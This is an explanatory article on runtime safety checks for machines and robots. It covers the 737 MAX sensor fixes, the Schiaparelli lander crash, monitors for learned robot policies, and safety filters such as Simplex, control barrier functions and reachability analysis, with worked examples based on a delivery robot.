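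When the two angles are within 5.5 degrees of each other, the software also takes the middle value of those angles and its own previous output. If one sensor holds steady at 4 degrees, the other swings between 1 and 7, and the previous output was 4, the middle value stays at 4. This smooths out a small oscillation, but the previous output is not an independent measurement, so it could not replace a third sensor if the two sensors kept disagreeing.

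The original electronics checked the sensors only for electrical faults, such as a broken wire. A bent or badly calibrated vane still produces a normal electrical signal, so the computer labelled its readings "valid". The FAA calls such data "valid erroneous". If the electronics detect an electrical fault in one sensor, the new software still lets MCAS rely on the other alone. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. MCAS can also now act only once each time the angle becomes high, and can move the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees. These limits seem at least as important as the low probability, since they would leave the pilots in control even if the FAA's estimate were wrong.

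### Schiaparelli: an alarm with the wrong response

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) summarizes the official inquiry into its crash, which Tolker-Nielsen chaired. When the parachute opened, the lander swung so fast that its rotation exceeded the range of its motion sensor. The sensor correctly flagged that it had reached its maximum reading. While the flag was up, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at that maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth.

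The project team expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it stayed up for much longer. At an illustrative 180 degrees a second, steady turning adds up to 2.7 degrees in 15 milliseconds and 162 degrees in 0.9 seconds. The software's estimate of the lander's orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

The lander then switched on its radar, which measured the distance to the ground along the lander's own axis. To get the height, the software multiplied this distance R by the cosine of the estimated tilt θ:

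h = R · cos θ.

For a lander hanging upright at 3.7 kilometres, the calculation with a tilt of 165 degrees gives an altitude of 3.7 × (−0.97), or about −3.6 kilometres, so the computer had placed the lander far below the surface of Mars.

A residual test running at the time correctly detected that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed for more than five seconds. But the designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from the radar. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without the radar, so they designed the software to use it anyway once the time ran out. The software did not check whether the estimated orientation was wrong.

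The negative height then met the condition for releasing the parachute. The software was to switch off the landing thrusters when the lander's combined energy of height and speed fell below a threshold. Per kilogram, this energy is

E = g · h + v²/2,

where g is 3.7 m/s² on Mars. A height of −3,600 metres contributes about −13,300 joules, while a speed of 100 m/s would contribute only +5,000, so the condition was met at once. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the computer activated the systems intended for use on the ground. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the surface at about 540 km/h.

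A one-line check that height cannot be negative would have exposed the error. Tolker-Nielsen recommends that check and several others, such as one that height cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second. The radar echoes were also evidence of the error, because an upside-down lander's radar would have pointed at the sky. The motion sensor's accelerometers also registered the rotation, because the sensor was not at the lander's centre of gravity. After the crash, the investigators used the accelerometers to confirm that the gyroscopes had worked properly.

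To save the lander, the software needed a backup mode as well as a check to detect the error. An aircraft can switch off a faulty function if it can fly without it, but a lander falling towards Mars still has to land. The inquiry board believed that the lander might still have landed softly after the error, for example by using the radar to work out its tilt. It also judged that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, in which case the other weaknesses might never have been found.

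### Silent failure

Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction*, lists Schiaparelli among accidents in which no component failed. The computer did not crash and the motion sensor still worked, but the software was acting on a false picture of the world. Engineers call this a silent failure. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives a formal definition, which in slightly simplified notation is:

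F = 1 if the safety layer authorises the action and (M = 0 or V = 0); otherwise F = 0.

M is 1 if the action would be acceptable in the true state of the world, and V is 1 if the evidence available at the time justifies acting. F is 1 when there is a silent failure. Or, who runs a company working on this problem, gives the example of a warehouse robot that travels at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a margin. An obstruction has reduced the distance it can rely on to 0.8 metres, but an out-of-date map makes the aisle look safe. The planner proposes a shortcut, and the motor controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as correct.

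The robot can't calculate M while running, because it would need to know the true state of the world. Investigators can work M out afterwards, and developers can do so in a simulator. V is more useful on board, since the robot can check how old its map is and whether its sensors agree. By this definition, a robot that drives on an old map and meets nobody has still failed silently. This seems right, because otherwise the fault would go unrecorded until somebody was in the aisle. The definition also covers Schiaparelli, even though an internal check had failed, because the software went ahead on evidence it had already found inconsistent.

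### When the monitor shares the error

Redundant sensors and separate monitors protect a machine only if they don't fail together. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a wrong reading in any hour. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong in the same hour is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or 3 in 100 million. Now suppose 5 per cent of faults have a cause that affects all three sensors at once, such as dust or a calibration error by the same technician. The chance that all three are wrong is then 0.05 × 1/10,000, or 5 in a million. That is more than 150 times higher, and a fourth identical sensor would barely reduce the risk.

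Common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several components fail together, can affect monitors as well as sensors. If a monitor uses the same scanner as the main computer, both will miss a glass door that the scanner fails to detect. Running the monitor on a separate processor protects against a crash of the main one, but not against bad data that reaches both.

The corrected 737 MAX shows why designers still share data. Its two flight control computers check each other's commands to the stabilizer. If the commands differ for a total of one second, measured by a counter that goes up and down, the computer that detects the difference blocks the other's commands. For this check, the standby computer switches to the same input data as the active one. The FAA explains that the check is meant to catch faults inside a computer, such as a failed chip. A wrong angle-of-attack reading would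 lead both computers to the same wrong command, so the aircraft also needs the separate comparison between sensors.

If the computers used different inputs, they would disagree more often when nothing was wrong. During Boeing's test flights of the new software, differences between the two computers' input data triggered a warning light, and Boeing revised the software. Boeing also had the standby computer use some of the active computer's commands directly to reduce false alarms from another monitor, and it added a further check on the shared signal. Sharing data reduces false alarms but makes a monitor less able to detect errors in that data, so a designer who does it should be able to name the other check that covers the shared data.

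The most reliable protection is to use sensors that work on different physical principles. Ultrasound reflects off glass that a laser may pass through, and a bumper switch works in the dark. But sensors of different types disagree more often in normal use, and someone has to decide what the robot does when that happens.

### Making the controller show its evidence

A monitor with its own cameras and scanners has to interpret the scene, which may require software as complicated as the controller it is checking. MIT CSAIL's *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars* describes one response to this problem, called certified control. The main controller sends a proposed action with a "certificate" containing its analysis and the sensor data behind it. A small program checks the certificate, and if the check fails, a simpler controller brings the car to a safe stop. The sensor signs its data digitally,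 so the main controller cannot invent or alter a reading.

In one demonstration, the main controller had to find the lane lines in a camera image. The certificate contained the signed image and a mathematical description of the lines. The checker tested whether the lines were parallel and the right distance apart, and whether they matched the markings in the image. On sample videos from a driver-assistance project, it caught errors in the lane detection.

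Another demonstration dealt with the false obstacles that falling snow produces in a laser scan. The main controller filtered out the snowflakes and submitted a certificate made up of points from the remaining scan, which covered the lane densely enough to rule out any obstacle above a certain size. On a small racecar, the checker accepted the certificate with simulated snow, but rejected one in which the filter had also removed cables hanging in front of the car.

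The delivery robot could use a similar test. Suppose its controller submits a row of laser points across an aisle one metre wide, all of them beyond the robot's stopping distance and none more than 5 centimetres from the next. Any post wider than 5 centimetres in front of those points would have blocked at least one laser beam. The checker only measures about 20 gaps and the distance to each point, without having to recognise a post or a person.

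The method guards against controller errors much better than sensor errors. A signature shows where a reading came from but not whether it is true, so the badly calibrated vane on flight 610 could have sent a false angle with a valid signature. A laser scan at ankle height also can't detect a shelf that sticks out at head height. The signed data must include the time, or a faulty controller could submit a genuine scan from a minute ago, when the aisle was empty.

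Designers also have to find a short, checkable argument for each kind of action. Lane lines and empty space suit the method because simple geometry describes them. A certificate for the claim that a person at the end of the aisle is about to step out would be much harder to write. By April 2022, MIT CSAIL had tested the idea on recorded video, in simulation and on the racecar. The tests show that small checkers can catch real errors, but not how often they would stop a car needlessly in ordinary traffic.

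## Do robots run by learned models check their actions often enough?

The checks described so far work best when a controller uses new readings many times a second. A robot run by a vision-language-action model (VLA) usually acts on new camera images far less often, because of action chunking. The model predicts a sequence of movements, called a chunk, from one observation. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, and the model then predicts another from new images. The number of movements the robot makes between predictions is the execution horizon. Some leading systems act for half a second to a second before using new images, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, an MIT study by Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026).

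The image behind each movement gets older as the chunk goes on. For the nth movement, its age is

age = L + (n − 1) · Δt,

where L is the model's latency and Δt is the time between movements. Park and Tulsiani (2026), in *πR²*, measured L at about 0.14 seconds for GR00T N1.7, a VLA from the chip company NVIDIA. Suppose this model drives the delivery robot's arm at 30 movements a second, with an execution horizon of 15. The last movement then starts 0.14 + 14/30 = 0.61 seconds after the camera took the image. A worker walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.9 metres in that time.

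The robot still uses other feedback in the meantime. The model often outputs target positions, and fast low-level controllers keep correcting the motors until the arm reaches them, as Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. This feedback shows whether the arm moved as commanded, but not whether the movement had its intended effect. If a worker shifts the parcel by 5 centimetres just after the camera takes an image, the controllers will still guide the gripper accurately to the parcel's old position.

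Half a second between images may be fine while a parcel sits on a shelf, but it is too long if the parcel slips from a raised gripper. A faster check, such as the force sensor in the wrist, has to detect the slip before the model's next prediction.

### Why not use new images after every movement?

Robots run by models that learn from human demonstrations usually do best when they carry out a moderate number of actions before using new images, rather than using new images after every action. Computing time is only part of the reason. Waiting for the model after every movement slows a robot down, but the same pattern appears in simulators that pause the world while the model computes.

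Zeng and colleagues argue that long horizons mainly make up for short memories. They trained diffusion policies, which are image-based models simpler than VLAs, on four simulated tasks: screwing a leg into a table top, pushing a T-shaped block into place, fitting a gear, and doing four kitchen chores. Each model received the two most recent frames and predicted 15 movements. The robot carried out between 1 and 15 of them (the horizon) before the next prediction. When the models learned from human demonstrations, success peaked at an intermediate horizon on every task. When they learned from an automated demonstrator that chose each movement using only information the model also had, a horizon of one was best on every task.

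People act on information the model can't observe. A person may pause for half a second to make sure of a grip, but two frames of a motionless hand don't show how long the pause has lasted. A model that predicts again after every movement may therefore keep waiting, or switch between two reasonable plans. In the table-leg task, robots with short horizons hovered and repeated their approach without picking up the leg. In the kitchen, one headed for the light switch, swerved towards a nearby knob and collided. A longer horizon commits the robot to one plan long enough to get past such moments.

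Two further experiments support this account. The researchers added hidden pauses and secret plans to the automated demonstrator, and the intermediate peak came back. They also gave models longer memories. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, the best horizon fell from six movements for a model with two frames to one or two for models with 16 or 20. Real robots showed the same shift on two delicate two-armed tasks, with 20 trials for each entry:

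| Task | Frames in memory | Success, horizon of 2 | Horizon of 4 | Horizon of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip one pill out of a bottle | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Tip one pill out of a bottle | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Slide a paper slip into a small bag | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Slide a paper slip into a small bag | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

With only twenty trials, these success rates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval runs from 70 to 97 per cent for the 90 per cent result, and from 53 to 89 per cent for the 75 per cent result. More memory doesn't always help, either. With 12 frames, success at a horizon of two fell to 75 per cent on both tasks, which the researchers attribute to a longer memory needing more training data.

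### The rival explanation: compounding errors

The older explanation is that small mistakes build up. A model learns from situations that its demonstrators reached, so a slight error can put the robot in one unlike any they demonstrated, where the next error is likely to be larger. Carrying out several movements per prediction gives this cycle fewer chances to repeat. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that chunking can prevent exponential growth of errors if the machine is stable by itself, so that the effects of small disturbances die away. A robot arm's low-level controllers help provide this stability. The result doesn't depend on pauses or hidden plans in the demonstrations.

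*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives worst-case formulas for a simplified setting. Over H steps, the loss for a model that chooses one movement at a time can grow in proportion to 2^H. With chunks of k movements, it grows at most in proportion to (k + 1)^(H/k). Over 20 steps, these factors are about a million for single movements and 121 for chunks of ten. Errors grow much more slowly in arms that closely follow position commands, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how a real robot would perform.

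Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation on the table-leg task. If compounding errors were the main reason for long horizons, reducing those errors should make short horizons best. With only 100 demonstrations, the best horizon was four movements even when the demonstrator had no hidden plans, so compounding errors matter when data are scarce. The best horizon barely changed between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations. The researchers also ran three rounds of corrections, each with 40 demonstrations of how to recover from the model's own failures. These corrections did not noticeably change the best horizon for models that had learned from a demonstrator with hidden plans.

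The results of Lazzati and colleagues do not completely fit either explanation. On 90 simulated tasks, the success rate was 69 per cent with one movement per prediction and 89 per cent with chunks. A "delayed" model, which chooses a new movement at every step but from an image several steps old, reached 94 per cent, so committing to a sequence does not explain the gain on those tasks. The researchers also found little relation between how strongly the demonstrators' behaviour depended on the past and how much chunking helped, which weakens the memory explanation. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the delayed model succeeded 52 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for chunking. The researchers suggest that a chunking model also benefits from learning to predict each movement from several earlier moments, much as averaging several forecasts improves on one.

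The memory explanation seems stronger when there are plenty of demonstrations, because the MIT experiments changed only the demonstrator. It is also more useful for safety, because a model with a longer memory can use new images more often without losing its place in the task. A delayed model reacts no sooner, since it bases every movement on an old image.

A large VLA had a similar problem on a real robot. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a model called π0.5 to pick cubes off a conveyor belt. One version barely moved during the first steps of each chunk. When it predicted again sooner, it received almost the same image, predicted the same slow start and never got going. It did best with a horizon of 15 movements, whereas a version with less training did best with five.

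### What happens when the world changes mid-task

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, measured how learned models cope with a sudden change. They ran each of 8,000 simulated cases twice, with identical movements until the gripper came close to an object. One run then continued undisturbed, while in the other the target or its destination moved, the camera shifted, the image became noisy, the lighting or background changed, or clutter or an obstacle appeared. Because the two runs are identical up to that point, any difference in average success comes from the change.

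All fourteen models' success rates fell after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The best performer, MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3 to 66.9 per cent. These net drops understate the damage, because a few runs succeeded only after the change. MolmoAct2 failed 1,336 cases that it had solved undisturbed, and solved 264 that it had previously failed. Across the models, 21 to 56 per cent of the cases solved undisturbed became failures.

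Moving the target or its destination lowered scores by 21 to 52 points, and camera shifts and image noise lowered them by 13 to 50. Obstacles lowered them by only 2 to 8 points, but this is little evidence about safety because the benchmark scores whether the robot finishes the task. A robot that stops harmlessly in front of an obstacle gets the same score as one that fails by knocking it over.

*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) added a third run, in which the change is already present when the robot starts the instruction. This separates the effect of working in a changed scene from the effect of being interrupted, which comparing only two runs can't do. The tasks are chains of five instructions, so any drop in performance can also be tracked from one instruction to the next. The main results cover ten models, with 1,526 cases each.

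Success on the interrupted instruction fell by 4.4 to 9.9 points. These losses are not directly comparable with the LIBERO-MAX figures. Each instruction is short, and the change never took place in 19 to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the model, often because the robot had already failed. The average still includes those cases and counts them as no loss.

A visual change, such as camera noise or a shifted view, lowered performance by 5.4 points less when it came mid-movement than when it was there from the start, probably because the arm was already partway to the right place. When Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the model's memory to the start of the instruction but left the image altered, every model lost this advantage. For physical changes, such as a moved target or a push on the arm, timing made no detectable difference; once a target has moved, progress towards its old position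 is of little use.

The changes also made models less likely to complete the next instruction. Among cases in which a model completed the interrupted instruction both with and without the change, its success rate on the next one was 5.0 to 16.8 points lower with the change, which was still in place. The loss was about the same whether the change had come mid-movement or at the start. If somebody knocks the delivery robot's camera and the robot still shelves its parcel, it may still fail with the next parcel, so it should check the camera first.

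### Using new images more often does not remove the loss

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also varied the execution horizon of four models on 800 of their paired cases. At all 18 settings, success was 11 to 23 percentage points lower after a change than without one. When one model, X-VLA, made fewer predictions, its success after a change rose from 10.8 per cent with new images every two movements to 39.2 per cent with new images every 16.

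Old plans explain only part of the failures. In six models that the researchers traced, the robot carried out an average of two to seven leftover movements between the change and the model's next image. But some robots failed with no leftover movements, on cases the same model could solve when the change was there from the start. CALVIN-MAX also suggests this. Four of its ten models make a new prediction after every movement, including both the model that lost least and the one that lost most. After a target moved, the gripper passed through the old position in only 27 of 150 failed runs. Even in failed runs, grippers turned towards the new position within a few steps, so the models had responded to the new image but could not finish the task from there.

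A robot's success also depends on whether it keeps moving while the model computes. Li and colleagues tested this on the conveyor belt. At a horizon of ten movements, robots that stood still during computation succeeded in 20 per cent of trials, while those that kept moving succeeded in 60 to 75 per cent. A shorter horizon makes a waiting robot pause more often, and the cube keeps moving during each pause.

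### Reacting within a chunk

A robot can also use fresh readings without making a full new prediction. Park and Tulsiani's method, πR², refines the next movements every 40 milliseconds using the latest joint angles and fingertip forces, which are quick to process, while slower image processing runs in the background. On a real arm, it caught a falling book in 11 of 20 attempts, against 5 for the best of three alternatives. It pulled a book from a pile in 12 of 20 attempts, against 8. In one recording, πR² stopped tightening its grip at about 50 newtons, while the best alternative reacted late, reached about 120 newtons and dropped the book.

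This helps most with problems the robot can detect by touch, such as a slipping parcel or a grip that is too tight. A worker who steps towards the arm doesn't change the joint readings until contact, so the robot still depends on its slower images or a separate scanner to detect the worker before then.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM-Chunk*, compare predicted outcomes with real ones instead. The VLA proposes several chunks at once, and a small additional model predicts what the robot should observe at each step of each chunk. At every step, the robot takes its next movement from the chunk j with the smallest mismatch

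‖s − s_pred(j)‖,

where s is a numerical summary of the actual observation and s_pred(j) is the prediction for that chunk. In one test, an arm had to insert a can into a box while somebody moved the box. The method raised success from 10 to 65 per cent. Computing five chunks took 0.63 seconds instead of 0.19, however, and the robot visibly paused. With 10 to 20 chunks on a remote computer, success was only 30 to 40 per cent.

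The mismatch is a kind of residual, but Chen and colleagues use it to choose a movement, not to raise an alarm. Their procedure always follows the chunk whose prediction is closest to what happened, even if that prediction is far off. A safety layer could set a limit on the mismatch and stop the arm when even the best match exceeds it.

### Detecting that a task is failing

A separate group of methods tries to judge whether the whole task is going wrong. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, read two signals from the VLA itself. One is how unfamiliar the situation is. Just before it outputs movements, the model represents the situation as a list of numbers, f. The detector compares f with the values from the training data:

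d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where μ is the average and Σ describes how the numbers normally vary together. For a single number with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 gives d² = (6/2)² = 9. The detector makes this comparison for each movement in the chunk and keeps the largest result.

The other signal measures how much successive plans disagree. Each chunk extends beyond the part that the robot carries out, so it overlaps with the next one. If the old chunk puts the gripper at 40 centimetres at some moment, and the new one puts it at 34 and spans 12 centimetres over the overlap, the disagreement at that moment is 6/12 = 0.5. Robots sometimes change plans for good reasons, so the detector smooths this signal heavily, giving each new value a weight of only 10 per cent. If the disagreement jumps from zero to a steady level, the smoothed signal takes seven new plans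 to pass half that level. At two plans a second, the seventh comes three seconds after the first, and a dropped parcel would have landed long before then. The unfamiliarity signal needs no smoothing, so the detector can respond to it sooner.

Both signals need an alarm threshold, which the researchers set by conformal prediction. In its standard form, developers record n successful runs, note the highest score in each and sort these scores from lowest to highest. To limit false alarms to a share α of successful runs, they set the threshold at the score in position

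(n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up.

With 39 runs and α = 5 per cent, the threshold is the second-highest score, at position 38. A new successful run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 40, so it has at most a 2 in 40 chance of exceeding the threshold.

This guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, but it holds only if new runs resemble the recorded ones, so different lighting or new shelves can break it. It limits false alarms but not the number of failures the detector misses. A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is also high for daily use. A robot that picks up 400 parcels successfully in a day could raise 20 false alarms, or up to 40 if each of the two signals has its own 5 per cent limit.

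Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six real-robot tasks, with about 80 runs for each model. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The combined detector scored 1.00 for X-VLA on a kitchen task but 0.63 for π0.5 on a task with cups. The two signals often caught different failures. With π0.5 on a block task, disagreement between plans scored 0.95 and unfamiliarity scored 0.73.

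The researchers measure timing with a score that combines accuracy and delay, where lower is better. The score was 0.21 for the kitchen task and 0.49 for the cups. Designers can use these scores to compare detectors, but they need the warning time in seconds to compare it with the time until harm.

The models had also had extra training on the tested tasks, so the real-robot scores don't show how well the detector would work on an unseen task. On a new task, even a run that is going well might look unfamiliar. The researchers mention an earlier detector, SAFE, that learns from both recorded failures and successes across many tasks, but collecting failures is expensive and can be dangerous.

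A detector of this kind estimates whether the whole task will fail, not whether a particular action worked, so it does not count as feedback for each action. If the delivery robot's gripper closes just beside a parcel, the scene may look familiar and successive plans may agree, in which case the detector would raise no alarm. The wrist sensor would show the missing weight as soon as the arm lifted. The detector also depends on the same camera images as the model it monitors. But it can respond to problems nobody thought to fit a sensor for, such as a robot that keeps hovering over a shelf and changing its plan. It therefore usefully supplements the sensors that check individual actions, but it can't replace them.

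## How does a safety layer block a physically dangerous command?

Most of the checks described so far show what a command did after the robot carried it out. To block a dangerous command, a safety layer has to judge it in advance. It also has to look beyond the present moment, because an action that breaks no constraint now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but it will in about 14 milliseconds whatever the driver does.

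Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which some available command can keep the machine out of harm indefinitely. The car is still in the constraint set but has left the safe set.

### The safe set of a braking robot

Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 1.2 m/s towards a worker who is standing still 1.0 metre away. It can brake at up to 1.6 m/s² and must stay at least 0.2 metres from the worker. At speed v it needs v²/(2 × 1.6) = v²/3.2 metres to stop, which is 0.45 metres at 1.2 m/s. If d is the distance to the worker, the robot has this much distance to spare:

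h = d − 0.2 − v²/3.2 = 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.45 = 0.35 metres.

The constraint set contains every combination of distance and speed in which d is at least 0.2, and the safe set contains every combination in which h is at least zero. At a distance of 1.0 metre, the fastest safe speed is 1.6 m/s. At the same distance and 1.8 m/s, the robot would still satisfy the rule, but it would need 1.01 metres to stop and would hit the worker even at full braking.

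A set of states S is forward invariant if a machine that starts in it never leaves it:

if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ 0,

where x(t) is the state at time t. This is a property of the machine and its controller together. Under full braking, h stays constant, because every centimetre the robot travels shortens its remaining stopping distance by a centimetre. Under a controller that ignores the worker, h falls until it is negative. The safety layer's job is to make the safe set forward invariant whatever the task controller commands.

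Engineers often cannot compute the whole safe set, so they use a smaller forward-invariant set inside it. The smaller set still protects the worker, but it makes the safety layer intervene earlier than necessary.

### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture applies Sha's principle of using simplicity to control complexity. A decision module switches control from the task controller to a simple, verified backup controller when necessary. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex as a way to upgrade factory software without stopping production. The usual protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority. With three computers, upgrading one had no effect because the other two outvoted it, and upgrading two could stop the plant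 if the new software contained a bug. In a demonstration of Simplex, audience members could insert any bugs they liked into software that balanced an upright pole. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

At each update, the decision module predicts the state that the proposed command would produce. It lets the command through if that state is in the safe set and otherwise switches to the backup controller.

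Suppose the delivery robot's decision module runs ten times a second, and a faulty task controller keeps asking for an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². Starting 1.0 metre from the worker at 1.2 m/s, the module makes these predictions:

| Request | Predicted distance | Predicted speed | Predicted h | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.88 m | 1.25 m/s | 0.19 m | Accept |
| Second | 0.75 m | 1.30 m/s | 0.02 m | Accept |
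| Third | 0.62 m | 1.35 m/s | −0.15 m | Reject and brake fully |

When the module rejects the third request, the robot is 0.75 metres from the worker and moving at 1.30 m/s. It needs 0.53 metres to stop, so it comes to rest 0.22 metres from the worker, just outside the margin.

The robot starts in the safe set and stays there after every update. The check accepts only commands that keep the robot in the set, and the backup controller is designed to keep it there while braking. This guarantee depends on a correct decision module, a verified backup controller and an accurate prediction.

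The verified backup is often the hardest part of Simplex. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that engineers can calculate the backup controller and the switching rule directly if the machine's equations and constraints are linear. They have no direct method for nonlinear machines, which has limited the use of Simplex.

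The designer also has to know the region from which the backup controller can recover. If the estimate of that region is too large, the module may switch too late, and if it is too small, the module will keep taking over when the task controller is doing nothing dangerous. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reduces these unnecessary takeovers. It calculates many regions in advance, each for a narrow range of conditions, and combines those that match the robot's current situation. It can also choose among several backup controllers. The system kept a wheeled path-following robot safe when the researchers injected faults and when a controller trained on demonstrations was driving.

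### Control barrier functions: limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Simplex can only choose between two commands, so in the example the robot goes from accelerating to full braking within a tenth of a second. A control barrier function allows commands in between. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and for which the machine always has some command that satisfies

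dh/dt + γh ≥ 0.

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition lets h decrease no faster than γ times its current value. When h reaches zero, it cannot decrease further, so the machine cannot leave the safe set.

The distance to spare, h, is a barrier function for the delivery robot. Let u be the robot's acceleration, negative when it brakes. The distance d falls at the rate v, and v²/3.2 changes at the rate 2vu/3.2, or vu/1.6. Therefore

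dh/dt = −v − vu/1.6.

Putting this into the condition gives −v − vu/1.6 + γh ≥ 0, and solving for u gives

u ≤ 1.6 · (γh/v − 1).

With h = 0.35 and v = 1.2, a filter with γ = 1 per second requires the robot to brake at 1.13 m/s² or harder. With γ = 4, the robot may still accelerate at up to 0.27 m/s². The choice matters less as the margin shrinks, and at h = 0 both filters demand full braking:

| Distance to spare (h), at 1.2 m/s | Limit on acceleration, γ = 1 | Limit on acceleration, γ = 4 |
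|---|---|---|
| 0.35 m | −1.13 m/s² | +0.27 m/s² |
| 0.20 m | −1.33 m/s² | −0.53 m/s² |
| 0.10 m | −1.47 m/s² | −1.07 m/s² |
| 0 | −1.60 m/s² | −1.60 m/s² |

The figures for γ = 1 look harsh because that filter would normally have slowed the robot before it got so close. If the robot approaches at a steady 1.2 m/s, the filter with γ = 1 starts to slow it 1.85 metres from the worker, while the filter with γ = 4 starts at 0.95 metres. A smaller γ therefore makes the robot brake earlier and more gradually.

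The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the task controller wanted:

u_act = the u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to the barrier condition.

If the task controller commands 0.5 m/s² and γ is 4, the filter outputs 0.27 m/s². When the command includes steering as well as speed, the filter must solve a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. The solution may be to turn slightly instead of braking.

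The function with the stopping distance in it works as h because the robot can always satisfy the condition by braking fully, which makes dh/dt zero. The distance outside the margin, d − 0.2, doesn't work because its rate of change is −v. This doesn't contain u, so the condition doesn't constrain how hard the robot brakes. Finding a suitable h is the main difficulty for complicated machines with limited actuators, according to *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, a comparative review by Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026). *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that the systematic methods for finding one either scale poorly when several constraints interact or replace the safe set with a smoother one, which makes the filter more cautious.

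If the designer gets this wrong, the filter may reach a state in which no command satisfies the condition. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) reports simulations in which this caused eight safety violations for one barrier-function method.

### Reachability analysis: computing the largest safe set

Reachability analysis calculates the safe set instead of requiring a designer to guess a formula for it. The usual version, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, gives every state x a value:

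V(x) = the largest, over all possible control sequences, of the smallest future ℓ.

Here ℓ measures how far the machine is from breaking the rule. For the delivery robot, ℓ = d − 0.2. V(x) is the smallest clearance the robot will have if it acts as well as it can from now on. At a distance of 1.0 metre and a speed of 1.2 m/s, its best action is to brake fully, which stops it 0.35 metres outside the margin, so V is 0.35, the same as h. The braking formula is a solution to the reachability problem in a case where the solution is short enough to write down.

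For most machines nobody has such a formula, so a computer works V out on a grid of states. It begins by setting V equal to ℓ at every grid point. It then repeatedly applies the rule

V(x) = the smaller of ℓ(x) and the best V the machine can reach in one time step.

At 0.5 metres and 1.2 m/s, for example, V starts at 0.3 because the robot is still 0.3 metres outside the margin. As the computer repeats the rule, the low values of states closer to the worker spread back to this one, and V settles at −0.15, which means the robot cannot stop in time from this state. When the values stop changing, the points where V is at least zero form the largest possible safe set, to within the accuracy of the grid.

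The method can also account for a moving person. The computer then treats the person as an opponent in a game, and V becomes the clearance the robot can keep even if the person makes the worst movement the model allows.

The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. With 100 grid points for each quantity, distance and speed need 10,000 points. Adding sideways position and speed raises the total to 100 million. A car model in the review by Kim and colleagues has eight quantities and would need 10 million billion points. Engineers therefore usually do the calculation in advance and store the result. The robot can look up a value quickly, but the stored values are wrong if a heavy load weakens its braking or the rules change.

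A controller that always chose the command with the best V would never let V fall, so the robot could hardly approach anyone. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to override the task controller only when the state is close to the edge of the safe set. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) instead uses V as the barrier function. The filter then lets V fall gradually, and the designer does not have to invent h, but the computational burden remains.

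Some controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as "go forward", "wait" and "turn back", instead of setting an acceleration. A safety layer called a shield can remove dangerous actions from that list. Suppose the robot is about to enter a narrow aisle whose next passing bay is three moves away, and a forklift could reach that bay in two. Entering breaks no rule yet, but it may leave the robot with no way to avoid the forklift, so the shield removes "go forward". Hobbs and colleagues describe shields mainly in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error. Designers can instead penalise unsafe actions in the score that the controller learns to maximise, but penalties do not guarantee safety during operation.

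### Checking that a way out remains

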